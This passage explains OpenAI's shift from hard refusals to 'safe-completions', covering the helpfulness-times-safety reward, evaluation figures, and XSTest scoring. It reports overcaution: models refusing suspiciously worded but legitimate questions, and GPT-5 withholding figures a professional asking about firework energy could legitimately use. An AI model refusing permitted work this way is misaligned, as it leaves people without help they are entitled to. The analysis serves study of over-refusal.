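OpenAI has since changed how it trains its models to handle doubtful requests. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that OpenAI's earlier policy was to refuse outright any prompt that sought instructions for wrongdoing or too closely resembled one that did. They consider this appropriate for early models such as GPT-4 at its launch. Some of the over-refusal users met in early 2023 was therefore probably the result of policy rather than a failure of training.

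The new method, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, evaluates the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. It is meant for dual-use questions, whose answers have both legitimate and dangerous uses. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display and may be planning a celebration or building explosives. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which had learned to refuse, answered one version of a similar question in full but refused a more suspicious wording that asked for the same information.

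During training, each answer to a safety-related prompt receives a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, h, and another for safety, s. The reward is their product:

reward = h × s

With invented scores, three possible answers to a dual-use question might compare like this:

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical details | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
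| General advice without the dangerous details | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Training gives the model little reward for a dangerous answer or a useless one, which pushes it towards answers that are both safe and useful. A refusal can also score as helpful if it includes a good explanation and suggests safe alternatives.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with refusals and one with safe completions. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. In an automatic assessment using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT's users, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use questions and about equally safe on the rest, though it did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about wrongdoing.

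The results are more informative about how to decline well than about over-refusal. In the automatic assessment, helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. On these requests, a bare refusal scored 1 and safety advice scored 2. Helpfulness rose only slightly on harmless requests. A professional with a legitimate dual-use question may now get less information than before. o3 had supplied the fireworks calculations, but GPT-5 declined to give any figures and offered a checklist of questions for the supplier. OpenAI's scale gives credit for useful alternatives like this, whereas XSTest counts a reply that offers only alternatives as a full refusal.
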